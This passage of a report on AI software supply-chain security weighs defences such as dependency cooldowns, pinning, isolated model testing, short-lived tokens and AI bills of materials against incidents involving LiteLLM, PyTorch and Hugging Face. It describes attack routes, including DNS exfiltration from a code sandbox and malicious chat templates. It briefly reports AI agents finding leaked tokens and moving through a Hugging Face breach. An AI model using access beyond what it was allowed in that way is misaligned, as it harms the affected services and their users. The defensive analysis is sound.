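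The argument for waiting before installing a new release is that people find malicious releases of popular packages quickly. The security engineer William Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents from 2018 to 2026, in which waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Attackers controlled PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, for only 42 minutes in spring 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

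These lists include only discovered attacks, so they probably make discovery look faster than it is. A 2020 figure cited by He and colleagues is much longer, an average of 209 days before a malicious package was removed. That average probably includes many obscure packages that few people examined.

Waiting before installing a new package release works only if somebody else examines the release first. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers, and that if everyone waited, nobody would be left to get hacked and raise the alarm. Woodruff replied in a forum discussion of the piece that companies that scan new packages had found the malware in Trivy and LiteLLM, and that victims weren't needed to detect it.

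The LiteLLM record only partly supports this reply. The first known public report came from a victim whose laptop had crashed, which was lucky, as Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* also stresses. Scanners might still have found the malware a few hours later, which would be soon enough for anyone waiting three days.

Paterson would rather have the index hold each new release in a queue before anyone can install it. Some systems already have similar delays. According to Nesbitt, new packages in Debian usually spend 2 to 10 days in an unstable edition before they move on, and a community server for Ruby packages can hold releases for 48 hours. A queue would protect people who never change a setting, but it would need a way to let urgent fixes through sooner.

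The other common complaint about dependency cooldowns is that they delay fixes. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) doubts that waiting is effective and points out that it postpones every repair. In a simulation Savio describes in *Dependency cooldown considered harmful*, an eight-day wait was worthwhile only if a successful attack would do about 12,000 times as much harm as an unpatched flaw. Savio accepts that payment and identity services may reach that level.

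Exempting security fixes from the wait removes much of this drawback. Dependabot proposes them immediately, while users of pip and uv can override the wait by hand. A fix that nobody has announced as a security fix, like the transformers one, would arrive three days late, a small delay compared with the months that many users took to install it.

Attackers can also adapt by publishing code that does nothing for the first week. GitHub concedes that waiting to install new releases does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

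### Opening unfamiliar models in isolation

A developer can test an unknown model in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, that contains no tokens or personal files. They download the model's files without running them, copy them to the virtual machine, disconnect it from the network, load and test the model, and then delete the machine. If a pickle file or remote code runs an attacker's program there, the program finds no credentials and can't send anything out or fetch more code. A container starts faster but gives weaker protection, because it shares the core of the host's operating system.

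Blocking web traffic doesn't stop malicious code from sending data out through DNS queries, as the fake torchtriton package did in 2022. According to SANS Internet Storm Center, the environment where ChatGPT runs code blocked web connections but allowed DNS queries, and Check Point used these in a test to send data out and commands in. OpenAI fixed the problem on 20 February 2026, and there was no sign that anyone had abused it. Exempting Hugging Face from a block on web traffic would also be risky, since the ARTEX campaign of November 2026 sent its stolen data there.

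Isolation slows research. Large models take time to copy, some try to download missing parts when they load, and a virtual machine needs extra setup to use a graphics chip. There seems to be no published measurement of how much time a research team loses. But automated checks can be fast, and Ali and Case's ModelShield typically takes only seconds per model.

A team needs to test each pinned commit in a virtual machine only once. It can convert a pickle file to safetensors there and use the converted weights elsewhere. Somebody still has to read any remote code and the chat template, because a short test may not trigger anything malicious hidden in them.

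Isolating software from secrets and the network suits testing better than everyday use. A LiteLLM gateway, for example, needs keys and a network connection to reach AI providers.

### Making stolen tokens less useful

A secret store is a service that keeps credentials encrypted, gives each program only the ones it is allowed to use, and records every request. It removes the need for the `.env` files that developers accidentally publish. However, it can't protect a secret after a program receives it, because any library inside that program may be able to read the secret.

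Teams therefore also have to isolate programs that need different secrets from one another. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to split LiteLLM's pipeline into unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, each in its own environment. A malicious scanner would then find no publishing credentials. Separate environments take more work to configure and maintain, and more jobs fail because a token has expired or lacks a permission.

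Short-lived tokens help most when the attacker is slow. PyPI warns that an attacker can use a permanent token long after stealing it, as happened to Ultralytics in 2024. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents moved so quickly that even tokens that expired after a day would have lasted long enough for the attack. Narrower permissions would have helped more, because a single credential gave access to several clusters.

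Automatic revocation cancels tokens that people publish. The company that issues the tokens gives them a recognisable form, such as Hugging Face's `hf_` prefix. A scanner searches public code for that form and reports each match to the company, which cancels the token and tells its owner. This also protects the many developers who delete a leaked token but forget to cancel it. Any application that relies on the token stops working without warning, but this is a minor problem when strangers can already use the token.

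Searches for leaked tokens miss some. Hugging Face said in 2024 that it had expanded its search, but two years later the OpenAI agents still found working tokens in a public dataset. Keys for a company's internal tools, such as the one behind LiteLLM's October attack, are even harder to deal with because no outside issuer can cancel them.

### An inventory of models and libraries

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. An AI version adds models and datasets. CyberMaterial's *CISA releases AI SBOM guidance* explains that AI systems also need records of where a model came from, how it was fine-tuned, and which prompts and outside services it uses.

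An inventory speeds up the response to an attack but doesn't block it. On 24 March 2026, a company with a complete inventory could have searched all its products for the two malicious LiteLLM versions within minutes. Without one, it would have had to ask every team, and many developers didn't know they were using LiteLLM. An inventory of finished products leaves out laptops and build tools unless the company records those too. The inventory also has to record models' digests, because a name such as "Llama, fine-tuned" could refer to thousands of files.

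### The incidents and the practices

The two tables below show whether these practices would have stopped the main incidents. The verdicts are judgements based on public accounts, some of which are incomplete. "Prevented" means a team that followed the practice would have avoided the harm, even if others did not. In the rows on tokens and revocation, the team is whoever held the credentials. "Waiting" means waiting three days.

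The first table covers five attacks through libraries and tools. Safe model formats would not have stopped any of them, because none involved a model file.

| Practice | PyTorch, Dec 2022 | Ultralytics, Dec 2024 | Trivy, Mar 2026 | LiteLLM, Mar 2026 | LiteLLM, Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Limited: old lock files were safe, but users of nightly builds renew them often | Prevented: earlier versions were clean | Prevented: commits stayed clean when tags moved | Prevented: earlier versions were clean | Prevented: earlier versions were clean |
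| Waiting | Limited: the package stayed up for five days | Prevented: each version lasted under 13 hours | Limited: a wait covers new releases, not moved tags | Prevented: gone in 2 h 32 min | Prevented: gone in 1 h 44 min |
| Isolation | Prevented, if DNS was off too | Limited: an offline miner earns nothing | Prevented: a separate scan step would hold no secrets | Limited: a gateway needs keys and a network | Limited: a gateway needs keys and a network |
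| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Limited: stolen tokens would expire, but SSH keys might not | Limited: without the old token, no third or fourth release | Limited: a narrower token would have opened less | Probably prevented: no permanent PyPI token to steal | Limited: a narrower token could not have switched off the rules |
| Automatic revocation | Nothing: the attacker needed no token | Nothing: the token was not public | Nothing: the thieves kept the token private | Nothing: the thieves kept the token private | Prevented, if a scan had recognised the published key |
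| Inventory | Limited: finds affected machines | Limited: finds indirect users | Limited, if it lists build tools | Limited: finds indirect users | Limited: finds indirect users |
| Scanning | Nothing for five days | Nothing: users noticed the miner first | Limited: scanning companies reportedly found it | Limited: a victim reported it first | Limited: 49,000 downloads came before the block |
| Signing | Prevented, if pip had required PyTorch's identity | Limited: only the last two releases lacked records | Probably nothing: the attackers had the project's own access | Prevented, if earlier releases had records and installers checked | Nothing: the usual pipeline signed it |

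The second table covers harmful models and intrusions into Hugging Face.

| Practice | Spaces leak, May 2024 | Fake OpenAI model, May 2026 | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Mir2k models, Nov 2026 | ARTEX models, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Nothing: no harmful download | Nothing: no earlier good version | Nothing: the intruders used a new dataset | Limited: kept the harmless template for early users | Nothing: harmful from the start |
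| Waiting | Nothing: no harmful download | Probably prevented: removed soon after it trended | Nothing: workers process new datasets at once | Prevented: the harmful templates lasted about two days | Prevented: disabled the same day |
| Isolation | Unknown: the way in is not public | Prevented: no network to fetch the malware | Limited: a worker without credentials leads nowhere | Prevented, if the file stayed on the isolated machine | Prevented: nothing to steal and no way to send it |
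| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Limited: each stolen secret opens less | Nothing: it took passwords and wallets | Limited: one broad credential opened several clusters | Nothing: it took passwords and wallets | Limited: stolen tokens would be worth less |
| Automatic revocation | Limited: covers Hugging Face tokens, not other companies' keys | Nothing: no leaked token involved | Limited: would have cancelled 14 exposed credentials | Nothing: no leaked token involved | Limited: might catch tokens uploaded to the hub |
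| Inventory | Nothing: it lists components, not keys | Limited: finds who downloaded it | Nothing: no altered component reached users | Limited: finds copies | Limited: finds copies |
| Safe formats | Nothing: no model file involved | Nothing: the user ran a script | Nothing: the harm was in dataset settings | Limited: safetensors rejects added data, not templates | Limited: blocks the pickles, not the remote code |
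| Scanning | Nothing: no file to scan | Limited: HiddenLayer found it after it trended | Nothing: the harm was in dataset settings | Limited: only a later template scan found it | Limited: no warning on the second model |
| Signing | Nothing: no file to sign | Prevented, if OpenAI signed its model and users checked | Nothing: the intruders needed no signature | Nothing: Mir2k could have signed its own files | Nothing: an unknown account can sign too |

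Pinning and waiting, which the table lists in separate rows, work better together. A developer who made a new lock file at 11:00 UTC on 24 March 2026 could have pinned the malicious version of LiteLLM. With a three-day wait, the lock file would have named an older version. Woodruff recommends this combination, with the wait applied whenever a team renews its lock file. The developer with the customer complaints could set up both in an afternoon, but Spaces users can do little beyond limiting what each stored secret can access.

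### Official guidance and binding law

Most official documents on AI supply chains are advice. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency announced joint recommendations for protecting the data used to train and run AI systems (NSA, 2025). The FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

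NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) followed with broader guidance on 6 March 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised an earlier text for it with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, it should also shape what buyers ask and require of vendors.

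In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials, an inventory that supplements the ordinary software list. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects these contents to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). On 29 July, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and many partners updated the ordinary list in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

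The G7 list is voluntary, but related duties under the EU's AI Act will bind companies once they take effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (June 2026). The Act's cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, require providers, where appropriate, to guard against poisoned training data and poisoned pretrained components.

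The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Its reporting duties now apply, as ReversingLabs points out, so a manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. From December 2027, manufacturers must also check the outside components they use, including open-source ones, and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the direct dependencies. Volunteers who publish a library without a commercial purpose are exempt.

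The complaint sorter would probably fall outside both laws as long as the company only uses it internally, because sorting complaints by topic isn't a high-risk use and the software isn't being sold. If the company sold the sorter to other firms in the EU, it would be responsible under the Cyber Resilience Act for checking the pretrained model and the dozens of packages inside.
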